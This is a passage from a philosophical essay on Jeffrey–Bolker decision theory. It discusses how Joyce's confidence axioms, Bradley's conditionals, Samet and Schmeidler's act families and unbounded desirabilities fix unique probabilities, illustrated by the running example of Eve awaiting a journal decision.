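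Each opinion alone is compatible with Eve's preferences, so we have to divide the propositions further to see where she violates Coherence. She ranks "the journal asks for a revision, or it accepts the paper and the die shows 1 or 2" level with T, so it has probability 0.4 on every pair that fits her preferences. She must therefore think it exactly as likely as a ten-sided die showing 1 to 4.

But if a revision is likelier than acceptance and acceptance is likelier than rejection, this proposition is more than 4/3 as probable as acceptance. Its negation, made up of rejection and two thirds of acceptance, is less than 5/3 as probable as acceptance. So the proposition's probability is more than 4/9, which is greater than 0.4. With the numbers above, it is 0.6. Her beliefs and her preferences are each coherent, but nobody can rationally have both.

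Joyce needs to exclude such combinations for his theorem, and he does so with two axioms that mention both rankings. The more important one extends Bolker's test for equal probability to propositions that the agent does not like equally. Suppose Z is incompatible with X and Y and better than both, and X is at least as good as Y. If "Y or Z" is nevertheless at least as good as "X or Z", the agent must think X at least as likely as Y. Since X is no worse than Y, combining it with Z can lower the desirability as much as combining Y with Z does only if X is at least as probable. The second half of the axiom covers a Z that is worse than X and Y.

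For example, let Z be acceptance, X a revision, and Y "the journal rejects the paper and a coin lands heads". On the first of Eve's two descriptions, where c is 0, "acceptance or a revision" has desirability 0.33, while "acceptance, or rejection with heads" has 0.4. Combining acceptance with a revision lowers its desirability more, even though Eve likes a revision better than rejection, so she must think a revision at least as likely as rejection with heads.

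The other axiom concerns propositions that the agent regards as having no chance of being true. Suppose that she does not rank X level with Y, but is indifferent between Y and "X or Y". If X had any probability, the desirability of "X or Y" would be closer to that of X than Y's is. The axiom therefore requires her to be no more confident in X than in a contradiction, and it also requires the converse.

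From these two axioms, Bolker's axioms for preference, and de Finetti's and Villegas's axioms for confidence, Joyce proves that exactly one probability function fits both rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem as Bolker's with a primitive "more likely than" relation added. On this account, hopeful Eve and fearful Eve are in different states of mind, although they would welcome exactly the same news.

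### Whether the theorem assumes too much

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage wanted to show that rational preferences are enough to make an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Someone who doubts that beliefs ought to obey these laws is still committed to them by Savage's theorem if she accepts his axioms for preference and his way of inferring beliefs from preferences. Joyce's theorem gives her no such reason to accept the laws, because it assumes de Finetti's axioms, in which the additivity of beliefs is nearly explicit. An opponent can fairly complain that Joyce assumes what a representation theorem was supposed to prove.

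Joyce accepts that he assumes axioms for judgments of likelihood. In his chapter on causal decision theory, he calls the original project of reducing the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire "wrong-headed". He thinks it leads to an unacceptable form of pragmatism and forces theorists to make excessive assumptions about the agent's preferences, such as Savage's constant acts. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher who used Savage's theorem as a basis for causal decision theory, had also added axioms about the agent's beliefs. Joyce grants that some will see such axioms as a disadvantage, but he considers them quite appropriate.

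His argument about bounded desirabilities is strong evidence that the reduction fails in Jeffrey's theory, but it does not give the doubter a reason to accept de Finetti's axioms. She has to find them plausible in their own right. The axiom about adding Z is at least easy to defend, because adding the same extra possibility to both sides should not change which is likelier.

The extension also strengthens the case for impartiality. The best defence of that axiom starts from degrees of belief, and Joyce can use it without circularity because his agent has opinions about likelihood from the start.

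A realist about degrees of belief has to say what makes one description of an agent the correct one. According to the *Encyclopedia*, Lyle Zynda suggested that facts independent of her preferences might do so, but these facts are hard to specify. Joyce's answer is the agent's comparative confidence. We would usually have to ask her about it, so Joyce's method, like Ramsey's as Bradley reads it, depends on her reports.

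Few people could judge a paper's acceptance to be more likely than getting one of 368 sequences of coin tosses but less likely than getting one of 369. As with gaps in preferences, Joyce treats the axioms as conditions on how the agent could extend her confidence ranking. But if she could fill the gaps in several ways, several probability functions would still fit. Joyce notes that Jeffrey never insisted that a person's beliefs should fix a single one. The theorem therefore leaves some indeterminacy for someone with gaps, but it comes from questions on which she has no settled opinion and no longer depends on how much she wants things.

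### How much preferences should contribute

The philosopher Jason Konek counts Joyce with Koopman, Good, de Finetti and Savage among those who use comparisons of likelihood to explain what degrees of belief are, though Savage in turn defined the comparisons by preferences. Philosophers still disagree about whether such comparisons are the right foundation. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), Elliott contrasts this "epistemic" approach with a "decision-theoretic" one, on which numbers for belief get their meaning from how beliefs and desires together produce preferences. He generally prefers the second, mainly because Bayesian theories routinely treat more than the order of the probabilities as meaningful, and the common epistemic approaches have trouble justifying this.

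The manuscript *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, written in or after 2024, makes a similar point about Joyce. It describes his theorem as the best-known one that takes both preference and confidence as basic, and traces the idea to a 1974 work by Jeffrey. It objects that Joyce's axioms for confidence are so strong that they determine the probabilities whatever the agent prefers, so preferences help to fix only the desirabilities.

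The manuscript's alternative makes very few assumptions about confidence and, like Ramsey's method, finds the utilities first and uses them to measure belief. It is meant for agents whose opinions are too coarse to determine probabilities. For example, if someone distinguishes only two states and thinks the first likelier, any probability above one half for that state fits her opinion. Her preferences may then explain why one of these numbers describes her better than the others. But the theorem uses Savage's framework, with finitely many states and every function from states to consequences. It therefore needs the gambles that Jeffrey wanted to avoid, so someone who shares his objection cannot simply adopt it in place of Joyce's.

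Eve's case suggests that preferences can also help measure belief without gambles. Her opinion that acceptance and rejection are equally likely would, by itself, fit probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, or of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Adding her preferences, which rank the three results and all their subdivisions by coins and dice, leaves only 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. Joyce's axioms require her to have enough opinions to reach these numbers without her preferences. If her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, she needs only one opinion that two propositions are equally likely, provided that she does not like them equally and that some permitted value of c agrees with the opinion.

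## Widening the ranking: conditionals, families of acts and unbounded desirability

Joyce's agent has two rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. For preferences alone to fix the probabilities, we must assume more about them than Bolker did. Richard Bradley adds conditionals ("if X then Y") to the things an agent ranks. Dov Samet and David Schmeidler have her rank the same events separately for each of many acts. Another option is to keep the same ranking and assume that its desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

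### Conditionals as objects of preference

Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, interprets preferring one sentence to another as preferring to learn that the first is true, and applies this to conditional sentences as well as ordinary ones. For example, Eve might be pleased to learn that if the journal does not ask for a revision, it will accept her paper.

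His later theorem, in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, starts with a Boolean algebra of ordinary propositions. He adds "if X then Y" for every ordinary proposition X and every Y, including a Y that is itself conditional, and he allows conditionals to be joined by "and" and "or". He assumes these equivalences:

- "If T then Y" is equivalent to Y.
- "If X then Y" is equivalent to "if X then both X and Y".
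- "If X, then if Y then Z" is equivalent to "if X and Y, then Z".
- "If X then T" is equivalent to T, and "if X then F" to F, unless X is itself F.

The last rule distinguishes "if X then Y" from "not X, or Y". When Y is F, "not X, or Y" is "not X", which may well be true. Bolker's algebra already contains "not X, or Y", so a conditional with that meaning would add nothing to the ranking.

If we put T at 0, the desirability of a conditional is

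U(if X then Y) = P(X) × [U(X and Y) − U(X)].

If X is false, the conditional makes no difference. If X is true, it raises the agent's prospects from U(X) to U(X and Y), so the improvement is weighted by the probability of X.

If c is 0, Eve has the probabilities and desirabilities we started with. She gives "the journal does not ask for a revision" a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of 0.14, and she gives acceptance a desirability of 1. The conditional "if the journal does not ask for a revision, it accepts the paper" therefore has a desirability of 0.7 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.6. If c is 1, its desirability is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.3.

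We can compare the conditional with the ordinary proposition "the journal accepts the paper, or it asks for a revision and a ten-sided die shows a number from 1 to 6", whose desirability is 0.5 if c is 0 and 0.33 if c is 1. Eve therefore prefers the conditional if c is 0 and the ordinary proposition if c is 1. We could not have learned which of these descriptions was wrong from any preference between two ordinary propositions.

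Bradley can also value a conjunction of conditionals that covers every case:

U(if X then Y, and if not X then Z) = P(X)U(X and Y) + P(not X)U(not X and Z).

For example, take "if the coin lands heads the journal accepts the paper, and if it lands tails the journal rejects it". If Eve is indifferent between this and T, acceptance must be as far above the status quo as rejection is below it. That happens only when c is 0.5, so acceptance has probability 0.45, rejection 0.3 and revision 0.25.

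### The axioms and the theorem

Bradley derives the formulas we have assumed so far from a ranking of ordinary and conditional prospects that is complete and transitive and satisfies four other main axioms. The first is Bolker's averaging axiom, and the second is a similar axiom for conditionals. The third is that an agent prefers "if X then Y" to "if X then Z" exactly when she prefers "X and Y" to "X and Z". For example, whether she prefers "if it is hot, I drink lemonade" to "if it is hot, I drink soup" depends only on what she likes to drink in hot weather. The fourth is a form of independence. If two plans differ only in what happens if X is true, her preference between them must not depend on what they specify for the other cases.

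Bradley also assumes that she ranks a great many prospects. For any prospects he wants to compare, there must be a proposition like "the coin lands heads" that she thinks is as likely as its negation and that does not affect how much she likes those prospects. For any two prospects, there must be another whose desirability is the sum of theirs. For any ordinary propositions X and Y, there must also be a mitigating condition Z such that "X and Z" is exactly as desirable as Y.

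The proof follows Ramsey. A prospect W is the sum of Y and Z if the agent is indifferent between "if heads then W" and "if heads then Y, and if tails then Z". If c is 0, the sum of acceptance and rejection has desirability 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as "acceptance, or a revision with a die roll from 1 to 6". If c is 1, the sum has desirability 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the same as a revision. We can therefore learn about c by asking Eve which prospect is the sum.

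Bradley shows that sums of this kind obey the same laws as sums of lengths. A theorem of Otto Hölder then gives a scale of desirability, with T at 0, that is unique once we choose a unit. To find the probability of X, Bradley divides U(if X then Y) by U(X and Y) − U(X), and he proves that the answer is the same for every suitable Y. In Eve's case with c at 0, this is 0.6 / 0.86 ≈ 0.7, as it should be. So exactly one probability function fits the ranking.

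Bradley's theory also implies that the probability of "if X then Y" is the probability of Y given X, a claim he calls Adams' thesis after the philosopher Ernest Adams. For "if the journal does not ask for a revision, it accepts the paper", this is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. David Lewis showed that the thesis leads to conflicting results if conditionals obey the ordinary laws of logic and probability. We could then calculate this conditional's probability by considering separately whether or not the journal accepts the paper. The conditional has probability 1 given acceptance and 0 given non-acceptance, and weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3 instead of 0.43.

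Many philosophers have concluded that Adams' thesis is false. Bradley thinks the way people reason with conditionals supports it, and he gives up the assumption that all conditionals together form a Boolean algebra, although those with the same "if" clause still do. *Conditionals and the Logic of Decision* had already argued informally for the thesis from Jeffrey's notion of desirability. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) gives conditionals a possible-worlds semantics on which the thesis can hold without this difficulty.

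### Whether conditionals bring back the gambles

The conditional about the coin and the journal looks like one of the gambles that Jeffrey excluded. Bradley remarks that we can regard Savage's acts as conditional prospects of this form. Jeffrey objected that, to rank such a gamble, Eve would have to set aside her beliefs about causes and imagine that the coin controls the journal.

According to Bradley, a preference between conditionals is a judgment the agent makes from her present beliefs about two ways the world might be for all she knows. Nobody has to offer her the gamble or convince her that the coin affects the editor. He compares her to someone who judges, from where she is standing, how high one hill would look from one place and how high another would look from a different place, without having to go to both and compare what she thinks at each. This fits Bradley's earlier defence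 of Ramsey, in which the agent only has to report which possibilities she would prefer to be true.

His algebra also avoids the contradictory acts in Savage's theory. Suppose one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather". By Bradley's rules, "if it is cold, I drink lemonade in hot weather" is equivalent to "if it is cold, it is both cold and hot", and so to F, which nobody has to rank.

Jeffrey's objection still has some force. If Eve learns that either the coin lands heads and the journal accepts, or it lands tails and the journal rejects, her probability for heads falls from 0.5 to 0.43 (with c at 0), because acceptance was less likely than rejection. Bradley's formula for the conditional keeps heads at 0.5. This is often reasonable, since learning that a trip will be cancelled if it rains is normally no evidence about the rain. But if Eve is sure that the toss and the decision are unconnected,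 it is less clear why she should respond so differently to the disjunction and the conditional. She can answer by considering what she would want if the conditional were reliable, but then she is supposing something close to the arrangement Jeffrey objected to. His objection is weaker for "if the journal does not ask for a revision, it accepts the paper", which needs no such arrangement.

The assumptions about how much she ranks are a bigger problem. The mitigation condition requires some Z that would make even Joyce's asteroid strike as desirable as a thousand years of peace, so it is open to Joyce's criticism of Fishburn. Bradley admits that the condition is far from weak, but he thinks it only makes the proof easier, without distorting the result.

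The assumption about sums also requires desirability to be unbounded. If acceptance has desirability 1, there must be a prospect with desirability 2, another with 4, and so on, and similarly for bad prospects. The desirability of a conditional plan is an average of the desirabilities of ordinary propositions, so the ordinary propositions must be unbounded in both directions too, unless some more complicated compound of conditionals has the extreme values. But if the ordinary propositions are unbounded, Bolker's theorem already gives a unique probability function without any conditionals. Bradley notes that he could limit the assumption to prospects within certain bounds, though the proof would be much more complicated. Conditionals matter most in that version, and Eve's case, where the desirabilities are bounded, shows how they can fix the probabilities.

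### The same events under different acts

In Savage's model, a state of the world does not include the agent's own act, so it has no consequence until she chooses. But once Eve has submitted her paper to journal J, each state determines whether the journal accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, so she can rank events by how much she would like to learn of them. Samet and Schmeidler call such states comprehensive. They take the idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who needed it because one player's act is part of another player's uncertainty. For example, a cook who may have a rotten egg is uncertain what the seller chose to sell him, and the seller is uncertain whether the cook will throw the egg away. To describe both in one model, a state must include what each of them does.

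For a single act, their seven axioms include versions of averaging and impartiality. Another is that once Eve learns a consequence, further details do not matter to her. This helps a theorist identify the consequences. An event is a consequence if she likes it exactly as much as every more specific version that she does not treat as impossible, but not exactly as much as some less specific event. In Savage's model, the theorist has to assume a list of consequences from the start.

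One such ranking does not fix the probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler order the probability functions that fit it by "optimism" and the utilities by "contentment", and prove that greater optimism goes with less contentment. In Eve's case, if c is 0, the step from a revision to acceptance is 8 times the step from rejection to a revision, and the odds of acceptance against rejection are 0.75. If c is 1, the ratio of the steps is 2 and the odds are 3. The ratio times the odds is 6 in both cases. Her ranking fixes this product but not how much of it comes from her beliefs and how much from her desires.

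Their 2018 and 2019 drafts contain a further theorem for an agent who has a ranking for each of many acts. The 2019 draft has three axioms connecting these rankings.

- If an event makes no difference to one ranking, it makes no difference to any of them.
- If two acts have the same consequences throughout events E and F, then the agent ranks E and F in the same way under both acts.
- If she ranks E and F equally under each of two acts, then the test for which is more likely must give the same answer under both.

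If the family contains every act under which all the consequences are possible, the rankings taken together determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

For example, suppose a second journal, K, would ask for a revision whenever J would accept or reject the paper. When J would ask for a revision, K would accept the paper if a coin landed heads and reject it otherwise. If Eve submits to J, she is not indifferent between "J would accept" and "J would reject", so Bolker's test cannot compare their probabilities. But if she submits to K, both lead to a request for a revision, so she is indifferent between them and the test applies.

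Let Z be "J would ask for a revision and the coin lands heads", which means that K accepts. If c is 0, "J would accept, or Z" has desirability 0.11 under this act, while "J would reject, or Z" has 0.03. Eve prefers the former because J is less likely to accept than to reject, so adding that possibility lowers the desirability of Z less. If c is 1, the desirabilities are −0.36 and −0.17, and she prefers the latter. We can therefore learn whether she thinks J is more likely to accept or to reject by asking which of the two propositions she would hope is true after submitting to K.

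Samet and Schmeidler say that Bolker and Jeffrey could not do this because their theory has no acts defined on the same states. Eve only has to rank events, supposing she has already acted, and never has to compare one act with another. Her reports of what she hopes for would then be enough to work out which journal she should choose. Samet and Schmeidler think such reports are increasingly available, since people say a lot online about what they want.

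But no real journal behaves like K. A theorem that requires a ranking for every act under which all the consequences are possible needs nearly all of Savage's functions from states to outcomes. It excludes his constant acts, under which Eve would like all events equally, but keeps the artificial ones. Like Savage's theory, it assumes that a consequence is equally good in every state. So anyone who agrees with Jeffrey about gambles has much the same reason to reject this theorem, even though the agent ranks events rather than gambles.

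### Desirability without limits

If an agent's desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, so only one probability function fits her preferences. This result doesn't require new objects of preference or separate opinions about likelihood.

Savage's theory cannot allow an agent with unbounded utilities. Its domain would contain the St Petersburg gamble, whose prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on give it infinite expected utility. Suppose a coin toss gives her this gamble on heads and a prize on tails, worth 2 in one arrangement and 4 in the other. Both arrangements have infinite expected utility, so the theory must rank them equally. But she ought to prefer the second, which is better on tails and no worse on heads.

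Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because the prizes keep the probabilities that the agent already gives them, so their total v can be finite. But this works only if she is certain that nobody will ever offer her the St Petersburg gamble. If she gave the offer any positive probability, its contribution to v would be infinite, which would violate averaging. An agent with unbounded desirabilities must therefore leave the offer out of her algebra.

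Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey has explained what is special about preferences of this kind. One of his counterexamples to Harsanyi's theorem uses such a ranking. The state of the world is a number x between 0 and 1, the probability of a region is its length, and the value of x is log x − log(1 − x). The value rises without limit near 1 and falls without limit near 0, but slowly. The best thousandth of the numbers has an average value of about 7.9, and the best millionth about 14.8.

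A small change to this example shows why the special feature is so hard to recognise. A second agent has the same values, except that hers are capped at 20 and −20. She differs from the first agent only about numbers within roughly two billionths of either end. Their rankings differ only for propositions that depend heavily on these numbers or that are almost tied, so hardly any question would tell the two agents apart. Yet the first agent's preferences fix a single probability function, while for the second c can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05.

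The same example makes the difference less important. With c in that range, the second agent's probability for the top half of the numbers is between about 0.465 and 0.535. If her desirabilities ran only from −100 to 100, it would be between 0.493 and 0.507. The range shrinks gradually towards one value as the limits move outwards. So if someone's best and worst prospects are extreme compared with ordinary ones, her preferences nearly fix her probabilities, even if her desirabilities are bounded.

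This is useful to know about an agent who has such desires, but it is hard to see why rationality should require them. Eve is not confused just because acceptance is the best thing that could happen to her. Joyce's objection also applies, because how definite someone's beliefs are should not depend on how much she wants things. Broome suggests that assuming unboundedness only cancels the extra freedom Jeffrey's theory allows.

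### What the agent needs opinions about

| Source of uniqueness | What the agent ranks | What else the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative confidence (Joyce) | Propositions by preference, and again by likelihood | Axioms for confidence, and for how it fits with preference |
| Conditionals (Bradley) | Ordinary propositions and conditionals | Mitigating conditions, and a prospect equal to the sum of any two |
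| Families of acts (Samet and Schmeidler) | Events, once for each act | Every act under which all consequences are possible, and consequences equally good in every state |
| Unbounded desirability | Propositions | Better and worse prospects without limit |

One more opinion can be enough to fix c for Eve. She might think acceptance and rejection equally likely, or be indifferent between T and the conditional about the coin. She probably has a view about whether the journal is more likely to accept or reject her paper, and may well have one about what it will do if it does not ask for a revision. She is much less likely to have considered what she would hope for after submitting to a journal like K. The fourth approach cannot help her, because her desirabilities are bounded and no further opinion would change that.

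## Whether there must be complete possible worlds

A complete possible world is a way for everything to be, down to the last detail. Bolker's theorem requires every proposition in its algebra except F to divide into more specific ones, so none of them describes a single world. If propositions are sets of worlds, we might instead expect the most detailed ones to be true in exactly one world each. Bolker's requirement could be a harmless idealisation, a truth about propositions or a mistake.

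### Algebras with and without atoms

An atom is a proposition, other than F, that cannot be divided into more specific ones. If Eve considers only whether the journal accepts her paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, each of these results is an atom. Every finite algebra has atoms, because its propositions can be divided only finitely many times. An infinite algebra may or may not have atoms, and may or may not be complete.

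| Algebra | Atoms | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything we can build from Eve's three results | The three results | Yes |
| All sets of numbers between 0 and 1 | Each single number | Yes |
| Whatever finitely many tosses of a coin can settle | None, since another toss divides any proposition | No, it lacks "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss" |
| Sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that have a length, ignoring differences of length zero | None | Yes |

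Bolker's theorem covers only the algebra in the last row, and others like it. Ignoring differences of length zero removes the atoms, because "the number is exactly 0.5" has length zero and so becomes the same proposition as F. It also makes the algebra complete. If single numbers were propositions, a complete algebra would have to contain every set of numbers, and some sets have no length, not even zero. Once single numbers are no longer propositions, any collection of incompatible propositions is countable, since at most ten can have a length of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a length of a hundredth or more, and so on. A countable union of sets that have lengths also has a length.

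Joyce lists four facts that Bolker proved about atomless algebras. The most useful is that any proposition with positive probability has a more specific version with the same desirability and any smaller probability we choose. In Samet and Schmeidler's example, the region from 0.5 to 0.9 has probability 0.4 and desirability 0.79. If we keep half of its part in the middle third and half of its part in the top third, we get a region with probability 0.2 and the same desirability. The half we leave out also has probability 0.2 and desirability 0.79.

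Every proposition therefore contains something like a fair coin toss whose outcome the agent does not care about. By two of Joyce's other facts, if X is better than Y, we can find incompatible parts of X and Y that are as desirable as X and Y themselves, and choose them so that their disjunction has any desirability in between. So there are always equally desirable propositions to compare in Bolker's test for equal probability. In his 1998 slides, Bolker calls the impartiality axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". But these coins only divide propositions, and they cannot determine the weather as Savage's gambles could.

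### When there is nothing more specific to rank

Suppose Eve ranks only the seven propositions built from rejection (A), acceptance (B) and a revision (C), in the same order as before. She is not indifferent between any two of them, so the test for equal probability cannot be applied, and her ranking satisfies impartiality trivially. We can use Jeffrey's rule to calculate how much is lost, though the calculation does not come from any of the writers discussed here.

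Let rejection have desirability 0, acceptance 1 and a revision u. Comparing the seven propositions shows that Eve's order holds exactly when u is positive and

P(B)[P(C) − P(A)] / (P(C)[P(A) + P(B)]) < u < P(B) / [P(A) + P(B)].

The lower limit is always below the upper one, because [P(C) − P(A)] / P(C) is less than 1. So whatever positive probabilities we give the three results, some value of u produces Eve's ranking. Her preferences among these seven propositions therefore give us no information about how likely she thinks any of the results is.

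| P(A), P(B), P(C) | B | B or C | A or B | T | C | A or C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 |

When her ranking also covered every way of subdividing the results, the probability of acceptance had to be below 0.9 and that of a revision between 0.1 and 0.4.

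A strict ranking of finitely many propositions stays the same under any small enough change to the probabilities and desirabilities. With three atoms, we can vary two probabilities (the third follows from them) and three desirabilities. Two of these five numbers only set the zero and unit of desirability, so three remain free, whereas Bolker's theorem leaves only c free. With ten atoms, 17 remain free.

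More specific propositions reduce this freedom quickly. Suppose that Eve also ranks propositions about a fair coin that she does not care about. She is indifferent between "accepted and heads" and "accepted and tails", so by the test she thinks them equally probable. On her original numbers, "rejected, or accepted with heads" has desirability −0.09 and ranks above a revision, at −0.33. But with the probabilities in the last row of the table, "rejected, or accepted with heads" has desirability 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33, while a revision must be above 0.43 to fit the rest of her ranking. A single toss therefore rules out that row. Each further toss can rule out more, and if we continue without end, only the probabilities that correspond to some value of c remain.

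A ranking by likelihood can fix the probabilities even when the algebra has atoms. Mackenzie (2016) generalises Villegas's theorem about such rankings, which Joyce uses, to algebras that may have atoms. Besides a continuity axiom, he requires that for each atom there are three mutually incompatible propositions, each a disjunction of less likely atoms and each at least as likely as the atom. This condition holds, for example, if there are infinitely many worlds, each 0.9 times as likely as the one before. The next two worlds after any given one are together 1.71 times as likely as it is, the two after those 1.39 times, and the two after those 1.12 times.

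A finite algebra cannot satisfy Mackenzie's condition, because it has a least likely atom. His theorem is also about likelihood, so it does not give the conditions under which a preference ranking of an algebra with atoms has a representation in Jeffrey's form. But it shows that someone who believes in complete worlds need not give up unique probabilities, as long as there are enough worlds and their probabilities fall off slowly.

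### Whether anything has a value independent of belief

The case for Bolker's assumption is that nobody can describe a world completely. If you say that you will go swimming tomorrow, you leave open how cold the water will be and who will be there. You could add these details, but others would remain open, such as what your friends will talk about. A theory that starts with the utilities of complete worlds therefore assumes that people have attitudes towards things they could never specify.

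Broome thinks that a dispute about social preferences depends on this question. Some economists, including Peter Hammond, have proposed an "ex post" approach, which Broome defended in 1982. On this approach, society should respect people's unanimous preferences about final outcomes, but not necessarily those about uncertain prospects. Suppose that Ann and Ben both want their town to build a bridge. Ann wants more visitors and expects the bridge to bring them, while Ben wants fewer and expects it to take them elsewhere. Their agreement depends on contradictory beliefs, so it is a poor reason to build the bridge. According to the ex post approach, democracy may require us to respect what people want, but it doesn't follow that we must adopt their beliefs.

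Broome objects that preferences about supposed outcomes also depend on beliefs. Whether Ann wants more visitors depends on whether she expects them to spend money or to crowd the beach. Since every proposition in Bolker's theory can be divided into more specific ones, Broome concludes that none can serve as an outcome, so the ex post approach is not available.

This conclusion does not follow from atomlessness alone. If all the parts of a proposition are equally desirable, their probabilities do not affect its desirability. Eve likes every part of "the journal accepts the paper" as much as the whole, so its desirability for her does not depend on which part she thinks most likely, even though the proposition can be divided without end. Samet and Schmeidler use this property to identify which events are consequences for her. They quote Bolker's remark that the approach blurs "the often useful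 distinctions among acts, consequences and events", but a theorist can recover part of this distinction from the agent's ranking if the ranking has the right form.

So it matters why we think propositions can be divided without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia's reason was that we can always ask how an imaginary coin would land. Eve does not care about the coin, so this gives us an atomless algebra but does not stop acceptance from being an outcome. The swimming example supports Broome better, because it leaves open details that matter, such as cramp. His conclusion also requires that, however much we specify, something that matters to the person is still undecided. This is plausible for most things people want, but it is a claim about their preferences and not a condition of Bolker's theorem.

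### Recovering worlds from propositions

A defender of complete worlds can also point out that Bolker explains the theory with an example that begins with them. In this standard case, each point s has a utility u(s), and the value measure v of a proposition is the integral of u, weighted by probability, over the points where the proposition is true. The proposition's desirability is v/P, the average of u over those points. Bolker notes that we can also recover u from P and v, as the Radon–Nikodym derivative of v with respect to P, which measures how much v there is per unit of probability near each point.

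For example, let the state of the world be a number x between 0 and 1, with value 2x − 1 to the agent, and let the probability of a region be its length. Suppose we know only her desirabilities for regions and want to find the value of 0.7. The region from 0.7 to 0.8 has desirability 0.5, the one from 0.7 to 0.71 has 0.41, and the one from 0.7 to 0.701 has 0.401. The desirabilities approach 0.4, which is 2 × 0.7 − 1. The proposition that the number is exactly 0.7 is not in her ranking, but we have found a value for it as a limit.

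This requires three conditions:

- The propositions must be sets of points.
- P and v must be finite and add up correctly even over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions.
- v must be zero wherever P is.

Bolker's theorem guarantees the last two, since continuity makes the measures add up over infinite sequences and only F has probability zero. Samet and Schmeidler do not assume continuity, but they need no derivative because each of their states determines one of finitely many consequences.

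Bolker's propositions need not be sets, but we can construct points for them. In 1936 the mathematician Marshall Stone proved that we can represent every Boolean algebra by sets. Each point is a consistent way of assigning "true" or "false" to every proposition in the algebra, and each proposition corresponds to the set of points at which it is true. If a coin is tossed endlessly and each proposition is about only finitely many tosses, a point is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. The sequence gives every toss a definite result, but no proposition in the algebra specifies the whole sequence. An atomless algebra likewise has complete worlds in Stone's sense, but an agent who ranks only its propositions never ranks a complete world.

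Mathematicians had developed much of this theory before Bolker, and his 1966 paper cites Maharam's *The representation of abstract measure functions* (1949). *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) defines a Riemann-style integral for algebras of sets and relates it to ordinary integration over Stone's points. For suitable functions, we can therefore calculate an average either by dividing a proposition more and more finely or by integrating over worlds.

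Stone's construction requires "A and (B or C)" to be equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", as in ordinary logic. This equivalence fails in the algebra from quantum mechanics that Bolker first studied. Bolker points out that the averaging axiom still makes sense there, and asks whether there is a useful decision theory for such propositions. The propositions in such a theory could not be sets of complete worlds in the usual way.

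The utilities we recover are unique only up to a set of points with probability zero. We could change the value of the world 0.7 from 0.4 to a million without changing any desirability. So the agent's ranking constrains the values of worlds taken together, but not the value of any particular world. These values also depend on c. If we exchange probability for desirability with c = 0.5, the value of 0.7 becomes 0.4 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.33. Adding worlds therefore does not make the probabilities unique.

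They do help with Broome's objection. Suppose the agent learns that the number is above 0.5. Her desirability for "it is between 0.2 and 0.8" rises from 0 to 0.3, because she now knows only the part from 0.5 to 0.8 is possible. Her desirability for "it is between 0.70 and 0.71" stays at 0.41. Evidence might make her think the number is nearer one end of this narrow range, but as long as the values of the numbers do not change, her desirability for it must remain between 0.40 and 0.42.

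If there is a function u, we can divide any proposition into parts on which u varies as little as we like. So even if no proposition is an outcome in the strict sense, some are so specific that beliefs hardly affect their desirability. Someone who favours the ex post approach could use these propositions instead of outcomes. But few people have preferences about anything that specific, so we would have to work out what Ann and Ben would prefer if they considered every detail that matters to them.

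### Rankings that could become atomless

As we saw, Joyce asks only that a rational person's ranking could be extended to a complete, atomless one. A complete ranking of a finite algebra can be extended in this way exactly when it has a representation in Jeffrey's form. If Eve's ranking of her seven propositions can be extended to one that satisfies Bolker's axioms, his theorem gives us a probability and a desirability for the larger algebra, and these also represent her original preferences. Conversely, suppose that some probability and desirability represent her original preferences. We can then imagine a machine that picks a number at random between 0 and 1, and assume that Eve does not care which number it picks. Dividing each result according to the machine's number gives a complete, atomless algebra, and her preferences extend to it without changing how she ranks the original seven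 propositions. The same reasoning works for every finite algebra.

Joyce's requirement is therefore much easier to accept than the claim that people already have infinitely detailed preferences, but it gives us less information. Since Eve's seven preferences fit any positive probabilities for the three results, her ranking has many extensions, each with its own range of c. To say that only c is unsettled, we must assume that she actually has the more detailed preferences, or at least that only one way of filling them in would be right for her.

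Joyce also uses atoms. In his 2000 paper he writes the desirability of a proposition as a sum over atoms, although under one of his axioms for confidence, any proposition with some chance of being true can be divided into less likely ones. In his chapter on causal decision theory, the atomic outcomes are combinations of an act and a state, such as taking an umbrella when it rains. He assumes there that how much an agent likes an atom does not depend on what else she supposes to be true.

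Taken literally, these assumptions conflict. If every proposition with positive probability divides further, an atom must have probability zero, and a sum over such atoms would also be zero. The assumptions are compatible if Joyce's atoms are the most specific propositions in the agent's decision problem, and the extension divides them only by things that don't matter to her, such as the machine's random number. Joyce's atoms would then be outcomes like Samet and Schmeidler's consequences, not complete worlds. The walker does not need to imagine a whole world in which she takes her umbrella and it rains, but she must describe the situation in enough detail to settle everything she cares about.

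Partition invariance makes this condition less demanding. If the walker later divides "I take my umbrella and it rains" according to whether the wind breaks the umbrella, the proposition's desirability does not change, as long as her original number already reflected how likely she thought the umbrella was to break.

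## Acts as propositions and the objection from causation

In Jeffrey's theory "I take my umbrella" is itself a proposition, so the walker can ask how likely anything else is given that it is true. She therefore does not need Savage's states, whose probabilities must not depend on her act. Jeffrey weights each possibility by its probability given the act A:

U(A) = P(S₁ given A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ given A) × U(A and S₂) + …

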